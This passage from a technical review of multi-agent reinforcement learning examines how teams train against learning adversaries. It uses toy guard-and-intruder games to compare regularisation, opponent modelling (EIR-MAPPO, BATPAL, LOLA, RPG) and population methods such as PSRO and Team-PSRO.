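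The pull does no harm here because the equilibrium is uniform. If catching the intruder at door 0 is instead worth 4 points and catching it at door 1 is still worth 1, the best separate policies send each guard to door 0 a third of the time, which guarantees 0.44 points. With τ = 1, play settles, but each guard goes to door 0 about 40% of the time and the guarantee falls to 0.36. A weaker pull causes less bias, but if it is too weak, play will not settle.

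A moving reference can remove this bias. The players let the regularised game settle, make the result their new reference, and repeat. If play stops changing from one round to the next, it matches its reference, so the penalty has no effect. This method resembles the stabiliser from control theory, which pulls play towards a slow-moving estimate. In the original two-guards game, the method works when τ is between ½ and 2. Above 2, each new reference is further from fair coins than the last.

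Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD, uses a moving reference and measures the distance from it with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Magnetic mirror descent*, or MMD, usually keeps the reference fixed. Its update is

π_new = argmax over π of { E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old) },

where q(A) is the estimated value of action A and ρ is the reference policy, called the magnet. The second term pulls the policy towards the magnet, and the third limits the size of the update. For two-player zero-sum games, Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, summarise what theory guarantees: R-NaD converges to a Nash equilibrium, while MMD converges to an equilibrium with some bias.

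According to *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023), MMD with a uniform magnet settles where each action's probability is proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value. If α = 0.1 and one of two actions is worth 0.1 less than the other, the policy still chooses the worse one 27% of the time. When the two actions are almost equally likely, α acts like a quadratic pull of strength 4α, so the two guards would need α above ⅛.

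Another option is to restrain only the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that a fully rational adversary produces the most robust policy but makes equilibrium hard to find, whereas a random one makes the problem easier but the policy less robust. Its curriculum starts with a more random adversary and gradually makes it more rational. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) also adjusts the adversary's regularisation during training, and reports better robustness than its baselines on two tasks. Both approaches address disengagement as well, because the team first trains against opponents it can sometimes beat.

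### Regularisation in large games

The best-known success of R-NaD is DeepNash, which Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues presented in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Stratego is a two-player board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. DeepNash learned by playing itself and reached the top three among human players on the Gravon games platform. This shows that it plays very well against people, but Stratego is far too large for anyone to compute DeepNash's exact exploitability.

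In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared seven algorithms on Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. They chose games small enough to measure exploitability exactly. For each game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 training runs.

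MMD and two general-purpose policy-gradient methods, PPO and PPG, got the best results. R-NaD sometimes matched them but usually did worse, as did the best of three methods based on older game-theoretic algorithms. PPO's success was surprising because it had a poor reputation in such games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, cites an earlier comparison in which PPO did worse than MMD.

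Rudolph and colleagues suggest that PPO and MMD do much the same thing. Both seek higher value, limit the size of each update and reward randomness. The settings that work in these games reward randomness more than is usual when training a single agent, so earlier researchers may have missed them. This fits the calculation for the two guards, where a weak pull fails and a stronger one works.

Rudolph and colleagues caution that they tested only one version of each older method and stopped after 10 million steps, when preliminary tests suggested all the algorithms were still improving. All five games are between two individual players. A team whose members act on separate observations may have several equilibria, and regularisation doesn't guarantee that training finds the best one.

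### Limiting each update

A *trust region* limits how far a policy can move in one update, usually measured by KL divergence. Li, Wang and colleagues apply this to cooperative teams in their paper on trust-region decomposition. They want to limit the change in the team's joint policy, but each agent updates its own. If the agents randomise independently, the divergence of the joint policy is the sum of the individual divergences, so a limit on the total can be divided among the agents. The paper's method adjusts each agent's share during training instead of giving every agent the same limit.

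Such limits prevent sudden jumps, but the worst-case guarantee is weak in long games. A KL limit of 0.01 allows an L1 change of up to 0.14. A change of that size by the opponent could move the team's value by its entire range when γ = 0.99, under the earlier bound of ε/(1−γ)². To guarantee a change of at most 1 point in a range from −100 to 100, the KL limit would have to be about 0.000000005.

Smaller steps also only slow the outward drift described earlier. If the guards share a coin, cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 helps by reducing the growth per lap from a factor of about 1.9 to 1.06. With separate coins, the growth per lap is still about elevenfold, no matter how small the steps are.

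### Critics that see every action

Many policy-gradient methods learn a *critic*, which estimates how good an action is and guides the policy's updates. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG, in which each agent's critic takes the actions of all agents, including opponents, as input during training.

A guard's critic that takes the intruder's action as an input no longer has to average over the intruder's choices. It only has to learn that the team scores 1 when all three doors match, and this rule never changes.

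Models that predict the environment also benefit from being given both players' actions. Holeček and Lisý trained two such models on a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubled the rewards whenever someone played paper. The model given both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while the one given only its own player's actions became less accurate than it was at the start of training.

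In longer games, the critic's target still moves. For a joint action (a, b), the value to learn is

Q(s, a, b) = R(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′).

The reward and transition probabilities no longer depend on the adversary's policy, but V(s′) still does, because it depends on what both sides do later. If a state's value can change by at most D, then Q can change by at most γD, which is only 1% less than D when γ = 0.99.

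Even with an accurate critic, the policy has to choose an action without knowing the opponent's. Lowe and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that agents can overfit to their competitors.

### Correcting old records

*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) offers two ways to deal with stale experience. One is to store in each record the probability of the other agents' actions when they took them, then weight the record by the current probability of those actions divided by the stored one.

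Suppose the intruder used to choose door 0 with probability 0.9 and now chooses it with probability 0.1. An old record with the intruder at door 0 gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and one with the intruder at door 1 gets a weight of 9. For two guards at door 0, the weighted success rate is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, which is correct. But most of the weight falls on a tenth of the records, so 1,000 old records are only about as informative as 123 new ones. The method also requires the adversary's action probabilities, which are available in a simulator but not from a real attacker.

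The other method is to give each record a *fingerprint*, a few numbers that indicate the stage of training it came from, such as the training iteration and how much the agents were exploring. The network can then learn different values for different stages instead of averaging over them. This doesn't require knowing any agent's action probabilities, but the network has to generalise from earlier stages to the current one.

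Foerster and colleagues tested both methods with cooperating units in StarCraft. Both make old data more representative of the current opponent, but neither predicts what the opponent will do after its next update.

### Preparing for a slightly worse opponent

Li, Wu and colleagues introduced M3DDPG, an extension of MADDPG, in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2019). Each agent learns as if all the others, including its teammates, were about to act against it. Finding their worst possible actions would require a lot of computation, so the algorithm starts with the actions they would normally choose and moves them one small gradient step in the direction that most reduces the agent's value. Agents trained this way outperformed MADDPG agents in simulated games that mix cooperation and competition.

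This makes a policy less dependent on the opponent's exact behaviour, but it protects only against nearby changes. Consider the guards with a shared coin, and let them assume that the intruder can shift its probability by up to d in the worse direction. Their assumed score is

½ + 2ac − 2d|a|.

If the intruder chooses door 0 with probability 0.9, then c = 0.4. With d = 0.1, the guards still always go to door 0. They score 0.9 now and 0.8 if the intruder shifts as expected, but only 0.1 if it later chooses door 1 with probability 0.9. Leaning towards door 0 stops helping them only when d is at least 0.4, which means they are preparing for an intruder that no longer favours door 0.

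## Can the team model the adversary instead of chasing it?

A team that prepares for every possible intruder gives up the points it could earn by knowing which one it faces. *Opponent modelling* is a way to recover those points. The team estimates something about the adversary and feeds the estimate into its own policy. It can estimate the adversary's current policy, such as how often an intruder picks door 0, or the adversary's type, meaning which of several familiar adversaries it is. It can also predict how the adversary's policy will change as it learns, and act in advance.

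### What a correct estimate achieves

Suppose the team may face several adversaries, and adversary z always plays the fixed policy μ_z. If the team's policy ignores z, the team has to relearn it whenever a different adversary appears. If the team instead uses a policy π(a | s, z) that takes z as an input, it faces a separate induced problem for each adversary, and none of these problems changes during training. When the adversary switches from μ₁ to μ₂, the team's input changes, but what the team has learned about each adversary remains true.

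The team usually has to infer z from behaviour, and Bayes' rule gives the exact way to do it. Suppose the two guards share a coin, play several rounds against the same intruder, and see its choice after each round. They know two kinds of intruder. The first picks door 0 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and the guards start out 80% sure that they face the first. Then the intruder turns up at door 1. The probability that it is the first kind becomes

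(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

The guards' estimate of the probability that the intruder will pick door 0 next falls from 0.74 to 0.35, so they move to door 1. A second sighting there cuts the probability that they face the first kind of intruder to about 5%. They need only one round to make the move because they already know how to play against both kinds and only have to recognise which one is there. The guards who relied on a replay memory of 5,000 episodes needed 2,500 episodes to make the same move.

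Since Bayes' rule never changes either, the state and the belief together form the state of a stationary problem. This holds only if the list of adversaries stays fixed. In adversarial training each μ_z keeps learning, so the belief accounts for jumps between adversaries but not for the drift within each one. Teammates also need similar beliefs. If only one guard sees the intruder at door 1, that guard moves there alone and the team scores 0.

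### Recognising an opponent from its behaviour

In *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early deep-learning version of this approach, He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016) gave a Q-learning agent a second network that condenses the opponent's observed moves into a short summary. The agent uses this summary to estimate the value of its actions. They tested the agent in a one-on-one football game on a 6 × 9 grid, against a hand-written opponent that either attacked or defended for a whole game.

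An agent trained only against the defender averaged −0.27 against the attacker, so it lost more often than it won. An agent trained against both, but without a summary of its opponent, averaged 0.81 against the attacker. Adding the summary raised the average to about 0.87, close to the 0.90 of an agent trained against the attacker alone. All of these agents scored about 0.5 against the defender. The opponent switched between these two modes but never learned, so the experiment tested only whether an agent could recognize the mode it faced.

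In *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett pointed out that most work handled either gradual or sudden changes in other agents, and proposed a Switching Agent Model to handle both. In policy reuse, a related approach, the agent keeps a library of responses, infers which known opponent it faces from its rewards and the opponent's moves, and picks the matching response.

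### Which teammate has been compromised?

A type can also record whether a teammate is still cooperating. In the game with hidden types described in the first section, where an adversary may take over one agent for a whole episode, Li and colleagues compare two ways of preparing. A team with *ex ante* robustness maximises its average result over the prior probabilities p(θ) of who is compromised, and never revises them. A team with *ex interim* robustness revises them as its history h grows, and so solves

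max over π of Σ_θ p(θ | h) min over μ of V_θ(π, μ).

Li and colleagues prove that the second team eventually does at least as well as the first against a worst-case adversary, because its belief converges to the truth as the episode gets longer. But battles are short, so the belief also has to converge quickly.

Exact Bayesian updating requires the other agents' policies, which an agent does not have once deployed. Li and colleagues therefore train a network to guess the types from an agent's own history, using the true types from the simulator as labels. They call the full method EIR-MAPPO. (MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO.)

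They tested EIR-MAPPO on a small matrix game, a foraging task and a SMAC battle of four Marines against three. After training, they froze each team and trained new adversaries to control each of its agents in turn. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three, and matched a team that was given the adversary's identity.

The same method without beliefs did worse, and one battle shows why. The adversary walked forward, and two half-health teammates fell back as if an ally were covering them. This exposed a third, badly damaged teammate, which the adversary destroyed at once.

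### Grouping adversaries by the damage they do

Knowing which members are compromised doesn't tell the team what the adversary wants. EIR-MAPPO assumes that the adversary wants the team to do as badly as possible. Kazari and Dán drop that assumption in BATPAL (Bayesian Type-Partitioned Adversarial Learning). Because the team cannot see an adversary's private goal, BATPAL sorts adversaries by the damage they do, which the team can measure.

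They first train an ordinary cooperative team, π₀, as a reference. Let V_max be its value when everyone cooperates, and V_min its value when one particular agent becomes the worst possible adversary. If that agent instead follows some policy ρ, the severity of ρ is

(V_max − V(π₀, ρ)) / (V_max − V_min),

which runs from 0 to 1. Kazari and Dán divide this range into K equal bands. For 2s3z they use V_max = 15.3 and V_min = 4, so with K = 4 each band is about 2.8 points wide. An adversary that leaves the reference team with 8 points has a severity of 0.65 and belongs to the third band. With five units that could be compromised, four bands, and the possibility that nobody is, the team has to distinguish 21 cases.

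For each band, BATPAL trains the adversary that does the most harm to the current team π while staying in its band:

minimise V(π, ρ) subject to l ≤ V(π₀, ρ) ≤ h,

where l and h are the band's limits. The adversary has to play two different teams, the current one to measure harm and the reference one to check the band. In the training objective, a penalty of −λ log(V(π₀, ρ) − l) − λ log(h − V(π₀, ρ)) replaces the limits and becomes very large near either edge. If the adversary strays outside its band anyway, its next update ignores harm and moves it back.

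Each agent also has a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step. The network reads the agent's own history and outputs a probability for each case, and the policy takes these probabilities as input. As in EIR-MAPPO, the labels come from the simulator.

The team and the adversaries update simultaneously. In theory, they learn at two speeds, with the adversary learning at least as fast as the team so that it stays near a best response. In the experiments, both sides had a learning rate of 0.0005, and each team update came with an update to at most one of the K adversary networks. Each adversary therefore updated less often than the team, the reverse of the theoretical scheme.

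### Do different amounts of damage mean different behaviour?

BATPAL's belief network can tell adversaries in different bands apart only if they behave differently. Kazari and Dán give a lower bound on this difference. If the reference team's value against two adversaries differs by D, the average KL divergence between the adversaries' policies is at least (1−γ)²D²/2.

The trap game from the second section contradicts this bound. With γ = 0.99, the team scores 67 points less against an adversary that springs the trap with probability 0.005 per step than against one that never does. The bound requires a divergence of at least 0.22, but the actual divergence is 0.005. The proof appears to leave out a factor of 1/(1−γ) from a standard lemma. Restoring it changes the bound to (1−γ)⁴D²/2, or about 0.00002 here. In a long game, then, two adversaries can behave almost identically and still do very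 different amounts of damage, and only experiments can show how well the beliefs separate them.

Another of the paper's guarantees does hold. A team that trained for band k and faces an adversary from that band falls short of its best response by at most k/K of the range from V_min to V_max. On 2s3z, that limit is 2.8 points for the mildest band and 11.3 points, the full range, for the most severe.

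### How well BATPAL works

Kazari and Dán trained BATPAL with four bands in four environments: a foraging task, a task in which three agents spread out over a set of targets, and two SMAC battles with teams of five and ten. They tested it against ten attacks. The table covers one of these, ACT, an adversary trained to minimise the reward of frozen teammates. Only the teams in the last column were trained against it. Scores are win rates for SMAC and rescaled rewards for the other two environments.

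| Environment | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Plain MAPPO | Team trained against ACT itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Spread | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| SMAC 2s3z | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| SMAC MMM | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

With no attack, BATPAL did at least as well as plain MAPPO in every environment, so its robustness did not reduce normal performance. Against ACT, it came within 0.03 of a team trained with advance knowledge of that attack in every environment except the foraging task.

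The paper compares BATPAL with three rival robust methods in four environments. Under the attacks the rivals trained on, BATPAL beat them in 7 of 12 comparisons, so the paper's claim that it "almost always" wins even under those attacks is too strong. One rival, Gen-Maxmin, trains against an adversary that attacks only half the time. Under that attack, it beat BATPAL in three of the four environments (0.68 to 0.38 in foraging). Another rival, RAP, trains against a population of adversaries.

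The approach also gets harder with more than one compromised agent, because the number of possible groups of compromised agents grows quickly. A version trained for three compromised units on the ten-unit map won 32% of battles when ACT controlled two units and none when it controlled three.

### Why would the true type help less than a guess?

Kazari and Dán tested how much the beliefs matter by training one version without them and another that received the adversary's true type instead of an estimate. On 2s3z against ACT, the team with estimated beliefs won 72% of its battles, the team without beliefs won 33%, and the team told the true type won only 34%.

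According to the paper, perfect information adds almost nothing because the type records how severe an attack is but not what kind of attack it is. During training, each label goes with a single adversary, so a team told "third band" can learn one fixed response to that adversary. ACT may fall into the same band but behave quite differently. A team that estimates the type can instead split its belief between several cases when an attack is unfamiliar, and training with uncertain beliefs gives it practice at hedging.

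This is plausible, but Kazari and Dán did not test it directly, and other results suggest caution. On the spread task, the team given the true type did better against DYN-1, another unseen attack, than the team using beliefs (0.78 to 0.67). On 2s3z, every change they made to BATPAL, including changes that left the belief network alone, cut the score against ACT to between 0.33 and 0.42. Full BATPAL won only 16% of those battles with three bands, compared with 72% with four and 79% with five. Since adding one band can change the win rate that much, it is hard to read much into the gap between 0.72 and 0.34 on one map.

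In EIR-MAPPO, by contrast, agents acting on their beliefs about types did about as well as agents given the true types. A type in that method specifies only which agents are compromised, which is useful to know whatever the adversary does next.

### Anticipating the next update

Everything so far estimates what the adversary is now. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, in which a learner takes account of how its opponent is about to change. Let θ and φ be the two players' parameters and V₁ and V₂ their values. An ordinary learner climbs V₁(θ, φ). A LOLA learner climbs V₁(θ, φ + Δφ), its value after the opponent's next step. For a small step,

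V₁(θ, φ + Δφ) ≈ V₁(θ, φ) + Δφ · ∇_φ V₁, with Δφ = η ∇_φ V₂.

Here η is the step size that the learner expects its opponent to use. The product on the right depends on θ in two ways: θ affects how much a given step by the opponent matters, and it affects which step the opponent takes. Foerster and colleagues keep only the second effect, because their aim is to shape the opponent's learning. The update becomes

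θ ← θ + δ [∇_θ V₁ + η (∇_θ ∇_φ V₂) ∇_φ V₁],

where δ is the learner's own step size. In a zero-sum game the two effects are equal, so leaving one out just halves the correction.

The guards with a shared coin show what the extra term does. Their score is ½ + 2ac, where a and c are the two sides' leanings towards door 0. The intruder's next step will be −2ηa, and the guards' equation changes from da/dt = 2c to

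da/dt = 2c − 4ηa.

The further the guards move from a fair coin flip, the more strongly the new term pulls them back, because the intruder can exploit their bias. With small steps and any positive η, play spirals into the equilibrium instead of circling it, even if the intruder learns in the ordinary way.

Guards who toss separate coins need much more foresight. If each anticipates the intruder's step, the sum of their leanings follows

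ds/dt = (1 − 2η)s + 2c,

and play spirals inward only if η is above ½. At a step size of 0.1 the threshold is 0.6, so the guards have to plan for a step six times as large as the one the intruder actually takes.

Foerster and colleagues found the same stabilising effect in repeated matching pennies, a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. With exact gradients, LOLA players reached this equilibrium 98.8% of the time and ordinary learners never did. With gradients estimated from samples, LOLA players reached it 93.2% of the time and ordinary learners 13.2%. This stability did not give LOLA an advantage over other players, as it finished near the middle in a tournament of learning algorithms on the same game.

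LOLA also needs the opponent's parameters. A simulator can supply them, but elsewhere the learner has to estimate them from the opponent's recent actions. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a game where two players do best by collecting only coins of their own colour. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour, while LOLA players with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated parameters, that share fell to about 60%.

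### Steering an adversary away from sabotage

Shaping can also make an adversary more useful to train against. Suppose two partners each follow one of two conventions, scoring 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. One partner can also wreck the task, which scores −1 whatever the other does. If that partner trains to lower the shared score, it will wreck the task every time, and the other will learn nothing because no policy it chose could change the score.

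*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage. To prevent it, the paper requires the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner policy. This rules out wrecking the task, which is never a best response, but allows following the second convention, which is a best response to a partner who does the same. If the partner always follows the first convention, the adversary will therefore follow the second, so the partner learns to mix the two, which guarantees it an average of ½.

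It would be hard to check this requirement directly, so Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) builds it into the training. The adversary never trains to do harm. It plays in a separate copy of the game with an extra agent, the manipulator, and learns only to score well there:

φ′ = φ + α ∇_φ U(φ, m),

where m stands for the manipulator's parameters and U for the shared score. The manipulator's goal is for the updated adversary φ′ to do badly with the real partner. Its gradient passes through the adversary's learning step, which is LOLA's device put to a new use. After training, the designer discards the manipulator.

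In one version of the game STORM, two agents that can't see each other score by collecting coins of the same colour. Ordinary adversarial training left the learner with a score of 0, while with RPG it reached 0.65 in training. Lauffer and colleagues then searched for partners that this learner would fail to work with but another agent could. The learner still scored 0.72 with the partners they found, while an agent trained with copies of itself dropped from 0.98 to 0.16.

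The method can also expose weaknesses in a finished agent. In a simulated kitchen, two copies of one agent scored 240 together, but RPG found a rational partner with whom that agent scored 4.6. The agent's strategy depended on both players walking clockwise round the kitchen, and the new partner walked anticlockwise.

All of this prepares a team for partners who are competent but unfamiliar. It doesn't help against a hijacked teammate that sabotages the task, and every agent in the STORM tests scored 0 against an adversary free to sabotage. Against an outside opponent in a zero-sum game, the rationality requirement changes nothing, because harming the team is already rational. The look-ahead can still help there. In rock-paper-scissors, RPG cycled like ordinary adversarial training until the manipulator looked more than about eight updates ahead, at which point it settled on the equilibrium.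 Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that RPG converges, and its gradient estimates are noisy enough to need large batches.

### The adversary can model the team

The adversary can use these tools too. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023) trained adversaries against a frozen victim in four simulated contests between two robots. An extra network learned to imitate the victim, and the adversary received both the state and this network's prediction of the victim's next move.

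In Sumo Humans, the adversary with an imitator won 72% of its matches, compared with 36% for the best earlier attack. In a penalty-kick game it won 89%, compared with 80%. In a third contest the two attacks did equally well, and in Sumo Ants both mostly forced draws. Bui and colleagues also hid the victim from the trained adversaries. In Sumo Humans, this left the earlier attack winning 1% of its matches, but the adversary with an imitator still won 66%, so it got much of its information from the imitator's predictions. The imitator mattered less in the third contest, where the earlier attack won almost as often without seeing the victim as when it could see it.

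A team that stops learning at deployment is ideal for an adversary to model, because its policy doesn't change while the adversary learns it. This gives the adversary another advantage from moving last.

### What can go wrong with a model

A model of the adversary built from past play may be out of date, because the adversary keeps changing. Bui and colleagues bound how much an adversary can lose when its victim's policy changes slightly, but the bound grows with 1/(1−γ)², like the one in the second section, so it guarantees little in long games.

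Lag does more than waste points. Suppose the guards with a shared coin respond to a running average ĉ of the intruder's leaning instead of its current value:

da/dt = 2ĉ, dĉ/dt = κ(c − ĉ), dc/dt = −2a.

The lag makes play spiral outward instead of circling, for every κ, however quickly the average catches up. LOLA has the opposite effect because its estimate runs ahead of the opponent instead of behind. Beliefs over known types suffer less from lag because they can shift within a few observations, as the guards' belief did, but they fail when the adversary becomes a type that is not on the list.

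An adversary can also deliberately mislead the model, and He and colleagues note that players may disguise their strategy early in a game. The guards who know two kinds of intruder are easy to fool if they always follow their belief. If they start undecided and the intruder alternates between the doors, they toss their coin in the first round and score ½ on average. They then believe with 90% confidence that the intruder favours the door it just used, so they go there and score 0. The second sighting leaves them undecided again, and the cycle repeats. They average ¼, whereas tossing the coin every time would have guaranteed an average of ½.

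The usual reply is to train the beliefs against adversaries that are learning to beat them. At the equilibrium that Li and colleagues aim for, the team allows for an adversary that hides. They prove that two-speed training converges to this equilibrium under certain assumptions, but proving convergence without restrictive assumptions is still an open problem. The BATPAL results suggest that hiding still helps the adversary. The DYN-1 adversary was trained to do damage while behaving fairly normally. In all four environments, BATPAL trailed a team that knew its adversary by more against DYN-1 than against the openly destructive ACT. On 2s3z, it trailed by 0.31 against DYN-1 and 0.03 against ACT.

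A LOLA learner assumes that its opponent learns in the ordinary way, so when both sides use LOLA, both assumptions are wrong. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each learner expects to shape the other without adapting in return. This can push LOLA away from good resting points, and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces the failure to learners that press ahead on the assumption that the opponent will give way. *LOQA* (2024) describes two later attempts to fix the problem. One blends LOLA with a more cautious look-ahead method that has strong convergence guarantees, and the other tries to make the two learners' assumptions about each other consistent.

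An agent could model its opponent's model of itself, and so on indefinitely, but Foerster and colleagues found no benefit from adding a second level in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two LOLA players each averaged −1.04 per round. When one of them switched to a second-order version, which models its opponent as a LOLA learner, it averaged −1.17 and its opponent −1.14. Unlike a team and its adversary, however, the players in that game can both gain by cooperating. In Letcher's zero-sum example from the third section, looking ahead does not make play settle if the learning rates are small.

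## Does training against many adversaries help?

A team that trains only against the latest adversary can forget how to beat earlier ones. *Population training* stores old adversaries, or trains several at once, and draws one at random for each episode. The team doesn't have to predict how its opponent will change, but it has to cope with every opponent it might meet.

### Why a mixture changes slowly

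Suppose the team trains against n stored adversaries with equal probability, and the designer adds another. The new one appears in 1/(n+1) of the episodes, so the average value of a fixed team policy π changes by

[J(π, μ_new) − J(π, old mixture)] / (n + 1).

If values range from −100 to 100 and n = 99, the change is at most 2 points, however unusual the new adversary is. Under the earlier bound, ε/(1−γ)², an adversary that shifts half a percentage point of probability might move the value by half the range. That shift applies at every step of every episode, so its effects can build up, whereas the new adversary affects only one episode in a hundred. In the trap game, if 99 adversaries never spring the trap, adding one that springs it with probability 0.005 per step lowers the team's value from 100 to about 99.3.

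The mixture of adversaries changes slowly only if the stored adversaries are frozen. If they all keep learning, the mixture can change as fast as a single adversary. Slow change also has a drawback, because training does little to prepare the team for a dangerous new opponent that appears in only 1% of its episodes.

The word "population" has other meanings in this field. *Population-based training* in the strict sense trains many learners side by side, replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest, and slightly changes the copies' settings, such as their learning rates. It searches for good learners and settings but doesn't by itself determine whom the learners play. In *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions and Online Opponent Modeling* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025), a population is a very large number of agents.

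### Fictitious play

Fictitious play dates from the early 1950s. In each round, each side plays a best response to all of the other side's past choices, weighted equally.

Suppose the two guards share a coin and both sides start at door 0. Each round, the guards go to the door the intruder has used more often, and the intruder goes to the door the guards have used less. A side facing a tie repeats its last choice. After 100 rounds, each side's record is within about 10 percentage points of an even split between the doors, and after 10,000 rounds it is within about 1 point. Each extra digit of accuracy therefore takes about 100 times as many rounds.

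Their current choices never settle, though. By round 10,000, each side stays at one door for about 400 rounds before switching. The latest policy is as easy to exploit as ever, so a designer who wants the benefit of the average has to store past policies and draw one at random for each game.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which can give stored policies unequal weights:

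1. Each side starts with one policy that acts at random.
2. Every stored policy plays every stored opponent, and the average results fill a payoff table.
3. A solver treats the table as a small game and assigns each stored policy a probability. These probabilities are the side's *meta-strategy*.
4. Each side trains a new policy with reinforcement learning, against opponents drawn from the other side's meta-strategy. Those opponents are frozen, so this is an ordinary induced problem.
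5. Each side stores its new policy, and the process repeats from step 2 until neither side can find a policy that improves on its mixture.

Several older methods differ only in how they weight the opponent's policies:

| Where the weight goes | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| The policy still in training | Simultaneous training |
| The latest finished policy | Repeated best responses |
| All finished policies equally | Fictitious play |
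| An equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games if its best responses are exact. Many games require it to store far fewer than all possible policies, but in the worst case it has to store every one first, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium uses all three moves.

Lanctot and colleagues also warn that a best response to an equilibrium learns nothing about situations that the equilibrium never reaches, so they give every stored policy at least a small probability of being played.

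### PSRO with two guards

The two-guards game is small enough to run PSRO by hand. In this example, the guards count as one player whose policies are joint plans, such as "both at door 0", and the solver finds an equilibrium of the payoff table. Each side starts with a random policy, which for the guards means that each tosses its own coin. When several best responses tie, a side keeps one it already has, not counting the random policy. If it has none, it adds the door 0 version.

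| Round | Team's stored policies | Intruder's stored policies | Team's mixture | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Random | Random | Random | 0.25 |
| 1 | Random, both at door 0 | Random, door 0 | Both at door 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Random, both at door 0 | Random, door 0, door 1 | Random | 0.25 |
| 3 | Random, both at door 0, both at door 1 | Random, door 0, door 1 | Half both at door 0, half both at door 1 | 0.5 |

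After round 3, no new policy helps either side, so PSRO stops. The guards play each of two joint plans with probability ½ and score ½, which is the most they can guarantee with a shared coin.

The guarantee falls to zero in round 1 because nobody has yet found the intruder that goes to door 1. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, note that PSRO often makes a policy more exploitable from one iteration to the next. They designed an alternative, anytime double oracle, to prevent this. If a designer using ordinary PSRO runs out of time, the latest mixture may not be the safest.

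The score of ½ also depends on the guards using the same draw. If each guard picks one of the two plans separately, they go to different doors half the time, so their score falls to ¼, no better than the random policy they started with. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (2020) describes the remedy as a coordination device that picks a joint plan just before the game and sends it to the team but not the adversary.

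### From PSRO to Team-PSRO

*Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2023) builds this coordination into PSRO. TMECor is the team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device, which lets the team use a shared random draw. Team-PSRO stores joint policies, each made up of one policy per teammate, and trains each new joint policy with MAPPO.

Training teammates jointly matters because if PSRO treated each guard as a separate player, it could get stuck at the scoreless equilibrium described earlier, with both guards at door 0 and the intruder at door 1. A joint best response moves both guards to door 1.

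Cooperative reinforcement learning can still miss that response if it starts from the old policy, where each guard's gradient is zero. If both guards start by acting at random, each finds the other at door 1 half the time and gains by going there more often. Restarting from scratch therefore has an advantage, but Lanctot and colleagues point out that it may mean relearning basic skills each time.

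*Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) instead trains teammates one after another and guarantees that the team's reward never falls. This guarantee alone would not make the guards leave door 0, because their reward there is already the lowest possible.

Team-PSRO converges to a TMECor if its best responses are exact. In large games, it estimates exploitability from how much the newly trained policies gain against the stored mixtures. Like other estimates that rely on trained opponents, this one can be too low but never too high. Finding an exact joint best response is NP-hard, so McAleer and colleagues suggest that resisting opponents trained with reinforcement learning may be a reasonable goal.

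Team-PSRO beat ordinary self-play in a four-player version of Google Research Football, a simulated football game, in which players couldn't see all their opponents. It did better on all three measures: Elo rating, goal difference against the built-in opponent, and a comparison of whole populations. The experiment shows that the method scales to a large game, but not how close the teams came to equilibrium.

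A variant called Mix-and-Match did better still. It pairs a player from one stored joint policy with a teammate from another, so ten joint policies for a team of two produce 100 combinations. The extra combinations add little time in football, where training takes far longer than evaluation. In small card and dice games, Mix-and-Match needed fewer rounds than the basic method but took much longer overall.

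### How large systems chose past opponents

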